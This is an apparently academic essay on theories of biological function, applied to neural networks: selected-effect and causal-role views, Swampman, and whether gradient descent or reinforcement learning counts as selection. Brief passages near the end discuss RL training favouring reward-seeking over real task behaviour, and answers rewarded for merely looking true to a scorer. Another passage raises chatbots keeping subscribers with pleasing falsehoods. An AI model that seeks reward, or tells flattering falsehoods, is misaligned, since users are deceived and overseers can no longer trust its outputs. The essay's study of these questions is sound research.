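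1. The part contributes to maintaining the system's organization.
2. That organization helps to produce and maintain the part.
3. The system produces different structures that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

The heart meets all three conditions. A flame fails the third, because its many chemical components combine to produce a single structure, the flame itself. Oxygen fails the second, because an animal doesn't make it, so oxygen has no function in the animal even though the animal needs it. On this account, unlike the selected-effect theory, making noise could be a secondary function of the heart if doctors diagnose by the noise and so keep the patient alive.

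A heart that cannot pump meets the second and third conditions but not the first, and Mossio and colleagues call this a dysfunction. The standard comes from the animal's class of systems, in which hearts do pump. The account must still explain why a failed heart belongs in the same class as working ones. If the answer is descent, the account still depends on history, though to a lesser extent.

A neural network fails the second condition. Its answers do not produce or repair its weights, which would stay the same if every answer were nonsense. Mossio and colleagues left artifacts for later work, but their treatment of reproduction suggests one way to extend the account. They propose that because reproductive organs do not maintain the individual that has them, these organs may have functions in a larger system that lasts over generations. A company and its chatbot might also form a larger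 system, if subscriptions pay for the servers and for training the next version. The chatbot's function would then be whatever it does that keeps the company going. A false answer would violate that standard only if it harmed the company, and a pleasing falsehood that kept subscribers might meet it.

Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, instead define biological functions as regular contributions to an organism's goals, which are survival, development, reproduction and helping others. Like García-Valdecasas and Deacon's proposal, this definition immediately gives a function to a new trait, such as a mutation that lets a bacterium digest an unfamiliar sugar. The word "regular" excludes luck. If a headache sends someone out to a pharmacy just before a bomb destroys the office, headaches do not gain the function of saving people from bombs.

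On this account, a part malfunctions when it fails to perform its function at an appropriate rate in an appropriate situation. Digestion slows during hard exercise because the muscles need the blood, and this is not a malfunction. The idea of a rate is useful for chatbots because nobody expects them to be right every time. But it provides no threshold for how often a chatbot can get capital cities wrong before it counts as malfunctioning.

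The larger difficulty is deciding whose goals count. A chatbot has no metabolism and no offspring, so the biological goals on the list are not its own. Dong and Piccinini say their account covers tools that organisms make, and presumably a tool serves its makers' and users' goals. A network's function would then depend on those people's goals, much as deployment functions do. Butlin holds that some trained networks have goals of their own, but he attributes those goals to how the networks learned.

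Brandon Conley proposes that an item malfunctions when it fails to play the role that similar items play in similar systems. Applying this to a damaged attention head means comparing it with the same head in undamaged copies of the model, so the proposal is harder to apply to a network that has no copies. Networks trained from different random starting weights may do the same job in different heads, so a researcher comparing them would first have to decide which heads correspond.

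### Function as a useful description

On an interpretive view, something has a function to the extent that treating it as having one helps us to understand and predict it. We don't need to look for a deeper fact about what it is for. This is close to Dennett's position. It suits a chess program well, because we can often predict the program's next move by assuming that it is trying to win, without knowing anything about its code.

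*Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a post on an online forum, distinguishes two senses in which a thing can be optimized for a purpose. It is "historically optimized" if some past process shaped it for that purpose, and "structurally optimized" if its present structure is what we would predict by assuming that such a process had shaped it. A trained network will usually be both.

Some AI alignment researchers have suggested a more precise test based on compression. One could describe a network that plays Go by listing all its weights, or by saying that it is a network of a certain size whose weights score well at Go and then adding the details this leaves out. If the second description is much shorter, there is an objective sense in which the network looks built to play Go. The length of the description still depends to some degree on what the describer already knows, because the rules of Go take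 many words to explain to someone who has never heard of the game.

The drawback of using present structure alone is that accidental arrangements count. Gas particles somewhere in the universe will at some moment spell out "1+1=2". The post observes that this would be a meaningful message by a structural standard but not by a historical one. It presents a choice between two notions, each with drawbacks, and reaches no firm conclusion.

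Neander argues in *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist* that a parallel view about mental states threatens, under pressure, to collapse into one of its rivals. On that view, what a mental state represents depends on what is useful to the person describing it. The same problem arises for functions. If an attention head is for copying names only because researchers find it helpful to say so, then strictly speaking it has no function. If it is helpful to say so because of some real feature of the head, a theory of function should describe that feature.

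### Swampman

The best-known argument against historical theories uses a story that Donald Davidson told in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, standing nearby. By coincidence, it also turns the tree into his exact physical replica. The replica, called Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and appears to write philosophy, and nobody notices a difference. Davidson still thought that the replica differed from him. It cannot *re*cognize his friends, since it has never met them, and he did not see how its words could mean anything.

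Critics of historical theories draw the opposite conclusion from the Swampman case, which is especially awkward for those theories when it concerns organs. The Swampman's heart pumps blood exactly as Davidson's did, but it is not a copy of any earlier heart, and no selection explains why it is there. According to the selected-effect theory, it has no function, so it would not have malfunctioned even if it stopped after an hour and the Swampman died.

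Millikan accepts this. In her 1989 defense of proper functions, she compared the double's heart to fool's gold, which has enough of the marks of gold to deceive people who know what the word means. Litmus paper turns red in acid, but turning litmus red is not what acidity is. Similarly, a complicated structure that works well is excellent evidence of a history of selection, and in the real world nothing so complex has ever lacked one. The theory is about that history, so an imaginary case of such a structure without the history doesn't refute it.

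Millikan's later paper *On Swampkinds* (1996) develops the reply and reports another from Neander, who pointed out that biologists define species by descent, so the Swampman is not human. Neander thought philosophers should not change the biologists' definition. Millikan agreed about the biology but asked why it should matter. She thought that without an answer, the dispute might be only about words.

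Millikan's own answer is that sciences study "real kinds", groups whose members are alike for a reason, so examining a few teaches us about the rest. Humans are alike because they inherit copies of genes from a common pool and because selection keeps removing harmful variants. The Swampman also resembles Davidson for a reason, since the story makes him a replica, but nothing connects him to humans in general. Other accidental arrangements of matter could vary in small steps from him to elephants and the Eiffel Tower, and no science could generalize about them as a group. Millikan says that because the Swampman belongs to no biological kind, he is neither tall nor short, and if his brain made good soup, making soup would be as much its function as thinking.

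This is a strong reply to anyone who offers the Swampman as an example of a creature with functions. But the story can also be used to test which explanations of a heart depend on its history. A physiologist's account of how the chambers squeeze and the valves close applies equally to the Swampman's heart, so it does not depend on selection. The explanation of why the heart is there does depend on selection, as does Millikan's reason for calling a stopped heart defective. The causal-role theorist is right about explanations of how a thing works, which include Wang and colleagues' account of the name movers.

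### Copied, merged and accidental networks

Millikan could treat the Swampman as a fantasy because nobody can make one. But engineers can copy a network exactly, and can produce similar networks in ways that have no close parallel in biology. Millikan did not write about these cases, but we can apply her definition to them if we assume, for now, that training can give a network's parts functions.

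The simplest case is a copied file. Matthen, in *Millikan’s Historical Kinds*, sees Millikan's use of copying as the central insight of her theory. Her definition covers "a copy, or a copy of a copy" of earlier items that performed the function, so a downloaded model inherits the functions of the original. If the download corrupts a few weights and a name mover head stops working, this is about as clear a malfunction as a network can have, because the head still has its function. In one of Millikan's examples, a mispronounced word likewise keeps the function of the word it was copied from.

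The copy may have a better claim to functions than the original. Training adjusted the original's weights in place, so it is debatable whether each new version was a reproduction of the last. Roloff explains that Garson and Papineau avoid this problem by allowing functions to come from selective retention as well as from reproduction. On a stricter reading of Millikan, a head's direct function might begin only when somebody copies a model that has proved useful.

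Engineers can merge two models, for instance by averaging each weight in one with the matching weight in the other. If both models came from the same base model and fine-tuning left a certain head unchanged in each, the averaged head is identical to the original and keeps its functions. If fine-tuning changed the head differently in each model, the averaged head may do something that neither version ever did. That new effect is not yet a selected function, however useful it is, because there are no earlier performances to explain it. Genetic inheritance differs from this kind of merging because a child receives whole copies of genes from each parent, not an average of them.

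In distillation, a new network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). The student may have a different number of layers, and its weights are not copies of the teacher's, so it inherits only behavior, and none of its heads inherits a function from a head in the teacher. Millikan lets learned behaviors and words have functions, and a student's tendency to answer "Canberra" might descend from the teacher's as a child's use of a word descends from its parents'. The student's internal parts, however, exist because they helped it match the teacher. If the teacher outputs "Sydney" and the student learns to do the same, those parts have done what the student's training favored.

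Some networks have no training history. A programmer can write the weights of a small network by hand, and Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind researchers released in 2023, turns short programs into weights for a language-model architecture. No earlier performance explains why these weights are there. On Millikan's theory, they can still have derived functions, which come from the programmer's purpose. Hurshman's objection to intended functions for parts would not apply when the programmer chose each part knowing what it would do. A compiled attention head and a trained one could be identical and have the same function of copying names, the compiled head because a programmer intended it to copy them and the trained head because copying them had lowered the loss.

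The remaining case is a file produced by chance. A model with a billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 16 billion bits, which a random generator could not realistically match. For a toy network with four weights of 8 bits each, the odds are one in about 4.3 billion, and a computer can make that many draws. But if a programmer runs the generator until a network works and then saves it, that network is not a pure accident, because the programmer kept it for what it does. A true swamp network would have to arise without anyone looking for it. On Millikan's account, its parts would have no functions, even though every experiment on it would give the same results as on a trained twin. It could acquire functions later if someone put it to use or trained it further. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* similarly suggests that the Swampman's thoughts might come to have meaning as his brain adjusts them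 to his surroundings.

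## Is gradient descent a form of selection?

Natural selection and gradient descent both improve things in small steps without planning ahead. In natural selection, animals vary, and the traits of those that leave more offspring spread. In gradient descent, a computer instead calculates a change to one network and makes it. Goldstein and Levinstein argued that a theory of function can ignore whether changes are random or directed. But a strict selected-effect theorist may think that other differences leave most of a network without functions.

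### Lewontin's conditions

In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin gave a recipe for evolution by natural selection that biologists and philosophers still use. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, quotes its three conditions, which are roughly these:

1. The individuals in a population differ in their bodies or behavior.
2. Different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates.
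3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

For example, if some finches on an island have longer beaks, long beaks help them get food, and their chicks inherit the beaks, then long beaks will spread.

A network in training does not meet these conditions as Lewontin stated them. There is only one network, so there is no population whose members could differ. Nothing reproduces either, because each update alters the existing weights. Even if each new version counted as the offspring of the one before it, every version would have exactly one offspring, so none would reproduce better than another. The variation is also directed, because each update is calculated in advance to be one that should reduce the loss, whereas a mutation arises whether or not it would help the animal.

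A network with a single weight, w, shows the contrast. Suppose its loss is

L(w) = (w − 3)²

The best value is therefore 3. The weight starts at 0, where the loss is 9. The slope of the loss is 2(w − 3), which is −6 at the start. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves the weight to 0 − 0.1 × (−6) = 0.6. The slope there is −4.8, so the next value is 1.08. The loss has fallen from 9 to 5.76 and then to about 3.69.

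A mutate-and-test search starts from the same place but does not calculate a slope. It tries adding 0.1 and subtracting 0.1, which gives losses of 8.41 and 9.61, so it keeps 0.1. From 0.1 it tries 0.2 and 0, and keeps 0.2. The search actually tried −0.1 and dropped it because its loss was higher, so −0.1 is a rejected variant.

Gradient descent never rejected a value. It replaced 0 with 0.6 without comparing the two, and it would have kept the new value even if it had been worse. With a step size of 1.1, for example, the first update would have moved the weight to 6.6, where the loss is 12.96. The weight therefore moved to 0.6 because of the slope at 0, not because of how well 0.6 performs.

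The two procedures are more alike once the weight reaches 3. The mutate-and-test search stays there because 2.9 and 3.1 both give a higher loss, and gradient descent stays there because the slope is zero. In both cases the weight keeps its value because of how that value affects the loss.

### Rivals without offspring

Some selected-effect theorists do not require reproduction. In *Functions and Populations*, Garson (2024) defends a generalized theory on which a trait's function is an activity that caused it to reproduce more, or just last longer, than others in a population. Neurons are his main example. They have no offspring, but some outlast others because of what they do, and Garson thinks this is enough to give them functions.

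His main argument is that the generalized theory keeps everything that made the traditional one attractive. It explains why a trait is there by what the trait did, and it allows for malfunction. It drops only the copying requirement, which he considers arbitrary.

The difficulty is that things can outlast others without having functions. On a beach, hard rocks erode more slowly than soft ones, but a rock's hardness isn't for resisting erosion. Garson first answered that the rocks are not a population, because one rock's erosion doesn't affect another's. Critics then described rocks that grind each other down in a pile, a rockfall or a tumbling machine. His 2024 version therefore defines a population as individuals of the same type that affect each other's prospects by using common resources. Two hungry mice running for one food pellet meet this definition, because whichever eats it leaves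 none for the other. Rocks in a tumbler damage each other but don't use up anything the others need, so they are not a population.

Competition in the brain helps show how this applies to networks. *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain* (Garson, 2012) describes experiments from the 1960s in which David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel deprived newborn kittens of sight in one eye. In a normal cat, about 80% of the cells in the visual cortex respond to either eye. In these kittens, the vast majority responded only to the eye that could see. The deprived eye lost its connections because the other eye was active. Disuse alone doesn't explain the loss, since kittens that grew up in total darkness, using neither eye, kept roughly the normal pattern. The two sets of connections may have been competing for a chemical that they need to survive.

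Garson contrasts this with what he calls neural construction, in which activity makes a connection grow without any other connection losing out. He holds that a connection must be strengthened *over* another to have a function, because nearly all growth that depends on activity reinforces itself. If being strengthened were enough, almost every connection in the brain would have a function, and the theory would be nearly trivial.

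Gradient descent can look more like construction than selection because it strengthens a connection when that would lower the loss, but how much one connection grows also depends on the others. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and its loss is (2a + b − 3)². If both start at 0 and gradient descent takes small steps, they settle at a = 1.2 and b = 0.6. If a were held at 0, b would grow to 3. By removing most of the error, a leaves less for b to correct. One could say the two weights compete for error, much as the mice compete for food.

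However, b does not disappear. Gradient descent alone changes the sizes of connections and removes none of them, so it is unclear which connections have outlasted others. Some common additions to training come closer to Garson's requirement. Weight decay also shrinks each weight slightly at every update, so a connection stays large only if it keeps lowering the loss. Developers sometimes also prune a network by deleting its weakest connections. Which connections survive then depends partly on what each contributed and how much error the others left. On Garson's theory, these connections plausibly have functions, but it is unclear whether connections in a network trained without such additions do.

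Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*, argues against Garson's generalization and for keeping Millikan's requirement of reproduction. Under that requirement, a connection can still have a derived function, which it gets from a mechanism whose job is to produce such connections. Garson accepts derived functions but objects that it is often hard to tell which mechanism gives a part of the brain its function. For example, a region that helps people recognize written words might get its function from a mechanism for recognizing shapes, for communicating, or for tracking any regular pattern. This objection is weaker for networks, because engineers choose the training procedure and write down the loss. But a function derived this way depends on what the engineers wanted the procedure to do, so training would not be its only source.

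### A single thing that changes

Arthur goes further than Garson by also dropping the requirement of a population. He defines cumulative selection, a broader process that includes natural selection as one kind. A system undergoes it if its features vary randomly over time, some of its states last longer than others, and each state lasts about as long as the states just before it. He takes the term and a version of his main example from Neander.

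The example is a lock with 23 wheels, each showing a letter, and a target phrase. Someone who spun all the wheels once a second would need about 10²⁵ years to hit the phrase by chance. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the search takes about ten minutes. This process produces a result that chance alone would practically never produce, even though there is only one lock and it never reproduces.

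Sober's toy sorts balls by size when shaken, but this is not cumulative selection. Arthur points out that a similar sieve filters a fixed collection without generating anything new. Gradient descent is closer to evolution in this respect than the toy is, because it produces weights that did not exist before.

Arthur counts stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of gradient descent, as cumulative selection. Each update uses the loss on a random sample of the training data, so the weights vary partly at random. They change quickly where the slope is steep and slowly near the best values, so better states last longer. A small step size keeps each state similar to the one before. He responds to the objection that the slope biases the variation by arguing that counting biased searches as cumulative selection does little harm. He says selective breeding still meets Lewontin's conditions even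 though people control the variation.

The comparison with breeding only partly answers the objection. A breeder controls which dogs have puppies by choosing some over others, whereas gradient descent involves no rejected candidates.

Arthur's condition of random variation is also a problem because, read strictly, it excludes full-batch descent, in which developers measure the slope on all the training data at once. Nothing in this process is random once the starting weights are fixed, as in the path from 0 to 0.6 to 1.08. Suppose two networks start with the same weights, and one learns from random samples while the other learns from the full data. If both develop a head that links "lamb" to "marinated" because the link lowered the loss, it would be strange for only the first network's head to have a function.

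Randomness also plays different roles in the two processes. Random spins produce the correct letters in the lock, whereas stochastic gradient descent finds improvements mainly by following the slope. Its random sampling mostly makes the estimate of the slope less accurate, though this noise can affect which solution the network reaches. Arthur would do better to drop the word "randomly" than to rely on this noise.

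His measure of success raises another problem. He calls a feature an adaptation if it makes a state last longer, but a weight can last without doing anything useful. For example, a common type of unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If an update makes that input negative for every training example, the slope for the unit's incoming weights becomes zero. Without weight decay, those weights never change again, even though the unit contributes nothing.

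Arthur's theory is about adaptation, not function, so he doesn't have to say that the dead unit is for anything. But the case shows that cumulative selection alone is not enough for a function. A marble in a gently shaken bowl is another example. It moves at random, stays longer near the bottom and never jumps far, so it meets all three of his conditions, but its position isn't for anything.

### Functions in degrees

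Whether gradient descent is selection may be a matter of degree. Matthewson argued in *Does proper function come in degrees?* (2020) that natural selection itself is graded. It acts more strongly on some traits than on others, it can weaken or reverse over time, and some groups undergo only a weak form of it. For example, animals spread thinly over a large area with plenty of food compete less than animals crowded around one water hole. We usually treat functions as all or nothing, so a selected-effect theorist has to explain how a graded process produces all-or-nothing functions.

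One could set a threshold, but Matthewson saw no natural place for one in biology. He tentatively preferred to let functions come in degrees too, which has odd results. If a quiet heartbeat ever led to an ancestor's death, perhaps because nobody noticed that the heart was failing, then making a noise would be a function of the heart to some tiny degree. A heart that merely went quiet would then be failing, very slightly, at one of its functions.

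Kingsbury (2023), in *New challenges to the selected effects account of biological function*, replies that the natural threshold is any selection at all. Traits may then have many more functions than we thought, but we can ignore the trivial ones. She doesn't think every useful effect would become a function. Noses still wouldn't be for holding up glasses, because holding up glasses never helped people with noses outreproduce people without them.

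If two connections compete weakly, because they share error and decay without use, they could have functions to a small degree on Matthewson's proposal and full functions on Kingsbury's. But neither proposal helps if gradient descent involves no selection at all, because Matthewson's requires some degree of selection and Kingsbury's requires enough to cross a threshold. Kingsbury's example of the nose relies on rivals, which gradient descent seems to lack.

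### The same path by different means

The strongest case for treating gradient descent as selection comes from mathematics. In 1976, the biologist Russell Lande published an equation for how selection changes the average of a trait in a population. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, gives it as

Δz̄ = G ∇ ln W̄

Here z̄ is the average of the trait, G is its genetic variance and W̄ is the population's average fitness. The trait's average moves in the direction that most steeply increases the logarithm of average fitness, and it moves further when the genetic variance is larger. This is gradient ascent with the variance as the step size.

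In the example with one weight, selection on a huge population of networks can match gradient descent exactly. The networks' weights start on a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 0.125, and each network leaves offspring in proportion to e^(−L), so networks with a lower loss leave more. Lande's equation multiplies the variance by a slope of 4.8, which moves the average to 0.6. Selection narrows the spread, but if mutation then restores the variance to 0.125, the average after the next generation is 1.08. The average follows the same path as gradient descent, but in the population vast numbers of networks with bad weights leave few descendants.

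Results from computing also connect gradient descent with selection. Grimmer describes 2021 work by Whitelam and colleagues on a method that changes a network's weights at random. The method always keeps a change that lowers the loss. It sometimes keeps one that raises the loss, but is less likely to do so the larger the increase. When the mutations are small, the method on average approximates gradient descent with random noise. As in selection, some variants fail, although there is only one network at a time.

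Grimmer objects that the rule for keeping changes comes from physics, not from the study of populations. He wants to derive training methods from evolutionary theory itself. He imagines dividing a large asexual population into small groups and following one group's lineage. Selection moves the group's average toward higher fitness, and chance makes it drift. He proves that the size of this drift must roughly equal the variance that mutation adds, minus any growth in the variance within the group. With noise of that size, stochastic gradient descent becomes a faithful simulation of Darwinian evolution. Adam, a widely used optimizer, also needs a change in how it carries momentum from one step to the next.

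This impressive result does not show that ordinary training is selection, because ordinary training lacks the special noise the result requires. Even with that noise, the computer would be simulating one group in an imaginary population, and the networks that lost out would exist only in the interpretation. The computer would be calculating the result of selection without any selection taking place, as a biologist does when calculating the average beak length of next year's finches.

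A more general result comes from Steven Frank, who in 2025 proposed a single formula for many kinds of learning and evolution. As Grimmer presents it, the formula is

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

The force f pushes the system toward better performance. The metric M scales and redirects this force, b is a bias such as momentum, and ξ is random noise. In Lande's equation, the force is the slope of log fitness and the metric is genetic variance. In simple gradient descent, the force is the downhill slope of the loss and the metric is the step size.

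The formula also covers Bayesian updating, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. When a doctor learns that a patient has a fever and raises the probability of flu, no hypotheses reproduce. So fitting the formula isn't enough to make a process selection, although the shared formula can explain why methods with different mechanisms produce similar results. Grimmer's own objection is that the formula divides methods into parts without identifying which evolutionary process, if any, would produce them.

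Evolution strategies sharpen the problem because they can follow the same path as gradient descent while actually testing competing variants. An evolution strategy makes several randomly altered copies of a network, scores each one, and moves the original toward the alterations that scored well. Researchers no longer use the method only on small networks; *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) used it to fine-tune large language models.

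In a simplified version of the example, with only one weight, the strategy starts at 0 and tests weights of 0.1 and −0.1, which give losses of 8.41 and 9.61. Dividing the difference in loss by the difference in weight gives a slope of −1.2 ÷ 0.2 = −6. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves to 0.6. The strategy then tests 0.7 and 0.5, and the weight moves to 1.08.

This is again the path that gradient descent takes. The strategy tested two variants, and one did better than the other, but it discarded both and kept 0.6, which it had never tested. Anyone who thinks that functions require rejected rivals has to decide whether the weight of 0.6 has the right history, since it came from a real competition that it did not win.

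We therefore can't tell from an average path what kind of process produced it. This is a serious gap for the selected-effect theory, which is about causes. The claim that hearts exist because hearts that pumped did better than hearts that didn't is about particular animals that lived and died, and an equation for their average leaves those animals out.

### Answers that compete

Reinforcement learning fits the traditional picture of selection much better. Suppose a chatbot answers the question about Australia's capital eight times, saying "Canberra" three times and "Sydney" five times, and a program rewards only "Canberra". The next update makes "Canberra" more likely and "Sydney" less likely, so one answer the chatbot actually produced gains at the expense of another.

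Lewontin's conditions now have clear counterparts. The attempts vary, the reward favors some over others, and later attempts resemble the favored ones. If the attempts were all identical, the model would not change, just as natural selection has no effect on a population whose members are all alike. The possible answers also share a limited resource, probability, because their probabilities must add up to 1. This comes close to Garson's definition of a population, although probability is a less ordinary resource than food.

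Even the requirement of copying is less of an obstacle when a model is trained with rewards. Garson notes that Millikan counts trial-and-error learning as a form of selection, because an animal repeats some behaviors more than others when they bring rewards. Similarly, a model's later answer of "Canberra" exists partly because earlier ones earned a reward. So a selected-effect theorist who denies that the products of ordinary gradient descent have functions could still accept that rewarded answers do.

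The equations are similar too, although how similar depends on the method. Suppose that a model gives answer A with probability p and answer B otherwise, that A earns Δr more reward on average, and that a single number θ sets the odds, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The expected reward then rises with θ at the rate p(1 − p)Δr. Ordinary gradient ascent changes θ at that rate. Since p itself changes by p(1 − p) for each unit of θ, the result is

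dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²Δr

A method called natural policy gradient corrects for how strongly θ affects the probabilities. It divides the first rate by p(1 − p), so θ changes at the rate Δr and

dp/dt = p(1 − p)Δr

This is the equation Arthur gives for a gene spreading under weak selection, with Δr in place of the gene's fitness advantage. Under the ordinary gradient, answers spread more slowly, especially rare ones. With Δr equal to 1, an answer the model gives half the time spreads at a quarter of the rate the gene equation predicts, and one it gives 1% of the time spreads at about a hundredth of the predicted rate.

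Ordinary reinforcement learning could still be selection despite the mismatch. A helpful recessive gene also spreads very slowly while it is rare, because it benefits only animals that inherit two copies, and biologists still call this natural selection. A different equation also shouldn't rule out selection if a matching one isn't enough to establish it.

Recent work on reinforcement learning uses such equations to predict what models will learn. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) presents natural selection and reinforcement learning as similar feedback loops, which "replicator-like" equations describe at different scales. In replicator equations, a type spreads if it does better than average and declines if it does worse. The gene equation is the simplest case. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation of this kind for language models whose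 answers a program can check. The equation implies that a correct strategy can become less likely if it does worse than average, so the model may give it up. Natural selection can likewise eliminate a useful trait when a better one spreads.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explore when training favors reasoning about the reward itself over behavior that earns reward without such reasoning. It hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, because reward-seeking can work across many tasks. Suppose 1,000 updates are divided equally among ten tasks. A trick that works on only one task has 100 chances to earn a reward, while a strategy that works on all ten has 1,000. The general strategy can therefore overtake the trick even if it starts out rarer. In the toy model, reward-seeking can become dominant when training is varied enough, even if it is very unlikely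 at first.

The starting point still matters. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates this with a model of "rich-get-richer" dynamics. In this research, the idea of selection leads to predictions about which traits will spread and when, so it is more than a metaphor. What a trait spreads *for* is a further question, because an answer can earn a reward by being true or by merely looking true to whoever scores it.

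In the usual forms of reinforcement learning, however, answers compete rather than parts of the network. In evolution, animals whose hearts pumped well competed with animals that had worse hearts. The eight answers about Australia all came from the same network, so no attention head competed with another version of itself. The answers differed because the model chooses its words partly by chance. After they were scored, the update adjusted the heads by following a slope, as in pre-training. An evolution strategy does test networks with different heads, so it provides rival versions of the parts.

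Pre-training is a less clear case. When a model raises the probability of "sugar" after "I like my coffee with cream and", it must lower the probability of other words, such as "salt". Its tendencies to predict the two words therefore compete for a limited resource, and the tendency that lowers the loss gains. But the training text determined in advance which word would gain, without the model first producing "salt" and failing.

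### Must something lose?

The disagreement is over whether a thing has a function only if it had real rivals that lost, or whether it is enough that its effects explain why it is there. The argument for requiring rivals is that a thing's effects can explain its presence without giving it a function. For example, a leak in a gas hose may persist because it poisons the people who try to repair it, but the leak has no function. Requiring selection excludes the leak, and Garson excludes self-strengthening connections in the same way.

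But gradient descent is not much like the leak. Even if a slightly larger hole would have poisoned repairers more reliably, that would not have made the hole grow, whereas a weight does change when a slightly larger value would lower the loss. Gradient descent responds to how the weight's present value compares with others it might have had, although it never tries the others. The evolution strategy found a slope of −6 by testing two variants, and gradient descent calculated the same slope. Anyone who insists on real rivals would have to say that a function can come from the test but not from the calculation.

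A strict theorist could defend this by saying that functions depend on what happened, and an untried value is not part of what happened. That is true of the untried value, but the calculation did happen. It depended on how the actual weight affected the network's outputs, and it caused the weight to change. Garson's argument against requiring copying also seems to apply to requiring rivals. Without rivals, we can still explain why a weight is there by what it did, and a damaged weight can still fail to do it.

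It may even be easier to explain a particular network's weights by gradient descent than a particular animal's traits by natural selection. Garson thinks natural selection explains only why stripes are common among zebras, and that a particular zebra has them because of its parents' genes and its own development. Kingsbury disagrees, and thinks the successes of an animal's ancestors partly explain its traits. This dispute doesn't arise for gradient descent, because it acted on the same network whose weights we want to explain.

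If selection doesn't require rivals, it becomes harder to avoid assigning functions to things that don't have them. A marble in a bowl also responds to a slope and moves toward slightly lower positions. One can answer that a weight affects the loss through the network's outputs, whereas a marble's height is just part of its position. This answer excludes the marble, but it doesn't exclude every physical system that settles into a stable state through feedback. Anyone who drops the requirement for rivals will need another condition, such as Shea's restriction to processes that build complex systems to bring about certain results.

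Those who keep the requirement can still find selection elsewhere in a network's history. Developers often train several versions of a model, test them and release the one that does best. If they choose a version because it answers factual questions more accurately than the others, it has beaten actual rivals, and its accuracy helps to explain why people are using it. But the people who choose have purposes of their own, and because they select among whole networks, their choice gives no separate function to a part that all the versions share.

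Dropping the requirement of rivals seems more reasonable, because selection is explanatory when differences in effects determine what stays, and they do in gradient descent. The choice matters most for parts that formed in pre-training, such as the step from a country to its capital. If selection requires rivals, training alone may not give that step a function, and a hardware fault that scrambled it would not cause a malfunction by any standard that training set. Without the requirement, the step can get a function from training, and the fault would stop it from performing that function.

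## What training selected for: the score, the truth or a stand-in

Even if training is a form of selection, we still have to work out what it selected *for*. When a chatbot says that Australia's capital is Canberra and a rater marks the answer up, the answer is true, the rater approves of it and the reward rises. Any of these facts might explain why the habit of answering that way persisted, and each implies a different standard for success. If the habit's function is to give true answers, the chatbot fails whenever it repeats a falsehood that raters believe, but if its function is to win approval, the same reply succeeds.

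### Flies, food and pellets

Philosophers usually discuss this problem using the frog that snaps at small dark things moving past it. In a pond these are mostly flies, but the frog will also snap at a pellet that someone tosses past it. Whether the frog has then made a mistake depends on what its detector is for. The detector has misfired if it is for detecting flies or food, but it has worked correctly if it is for detecting small dark moving things.

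Jerry Fodor argued in 1990 that natural selection cannot settle whether a frog's target is flies, food or small dark moving things. In the ponds where frogs evolved, the small dark moving things were mostly flies, and flies were food. A frog's survival depended on how many it swallowed, whichever description we use. This selection history therefore fits all three descriptions, and a theory that bases functions on it seems to give no way to determine when a frog is wrong.

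Sober's method of changing one property while keeping another fixed helps less here than it did with his toy. A frog could not have lived on small dark things that contained no food, but it would not have snapped at food that was large and pale. Both properties affected the frog's survival, so there was apparently selection for both.

Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, separates two sources of the problem. His example is a dragonfly with neurons that fire when a small target crosses its view, which lets it catch its prey about 95% of the time. The first source is the causal chain from a mosquito, through a pattern of light on the dragonfly's eye, to the firing neurons. The neurons could be for detecting the mosquito or the light. The second is that the mosquito has many properties that mattered, such as being small, nutritious and not poisonous.

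Artiga treats the pellets as a different puzzle. Fodor sometimes asked why a detector isn't for "flies or pellets". But the ancestral ponds had no pellets, so one could equally ask why it isn't for "flies or flying pigs". Following Kim Sterelny, Artiga regards this as a general problem about artificial categories, which theories of function don't have to solve by themselves.

Millikan answers this by looking at what uses the detector's signal. In the past, the frog's tongue and stomach did their jobs when there was food in front of the frog, and the pattern of light didn't feed it. So the signal is about food, and a frog that snaps at a pellet is wrong. Artiga agrees that this rules out the light, but he argues that it doesn't determine which property of the prey the signal is about, because being nutritious, being small enough and not being poisonous all help explain why catching the prey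 benefited the frog.

Neander looked instead at the mechanism that produces the signal. A frog's eye can respond to a fly's size, darkness and movement, but not to its food value, so she concluded that the detector is for picking out small dark moving things. In her view, a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet has seen what it was supposed to see. Shea's answer is closer to Millikan's, on the grounds that snapping persisted because it brought in food.

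These answers conflict less than they seem to, because the detector and the snap are different things. The detector may be for picking out small dark moving things, while the routine of seeing and snapping is for catching food. If so, when the animal snaps at the pellet, the detector has worked correctly and the snap has failed. We should therefore ask what a particular part was selected for before we ask about the whole animal, though this still leaves open whether the routine is for catching food or for catching flies.

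### One history, two descriptions

Training can produce a purer form of the problem. The one-weight network from the previous section had the loss (w − 3)². We can think of it as a network that predicts some quantity, such as a temperature, whose observed value is 3. If y is the observed value and f is the network's prediction, the squared error and its gradient are

E = (y − f)²

∇E = −2(y − f)∇f

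A second developer thinks in terms of probability. She treats the prediction as the center of a bell curve with a fixed variance, σ², and wants training to make the observed values as probable as possible. The logarithm of that probability and its gradient are

log p = −(y − f)²/(2σ²) + constant

∇ log p = (y − f)∇f/σ²

The two gradients differ only by a negative constant factor. One developer moves downhill and the other uphill, so both change the weights in the same direction. If the second developer's step size is 2σ² times the first's, every update will be identical.

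For example, if the variance is 4 and the first developer uses a step size of 0.1, the second uses 0.8. The first developer's weight moves from 0 to 0.6, as before. The second developer finds a slope of 0.75, so her weight moves from 0 to 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Both weights reach 1.08 on the next update. Nobody could tell which developer trained the network from a record of the weights or from experiments on the finished network.

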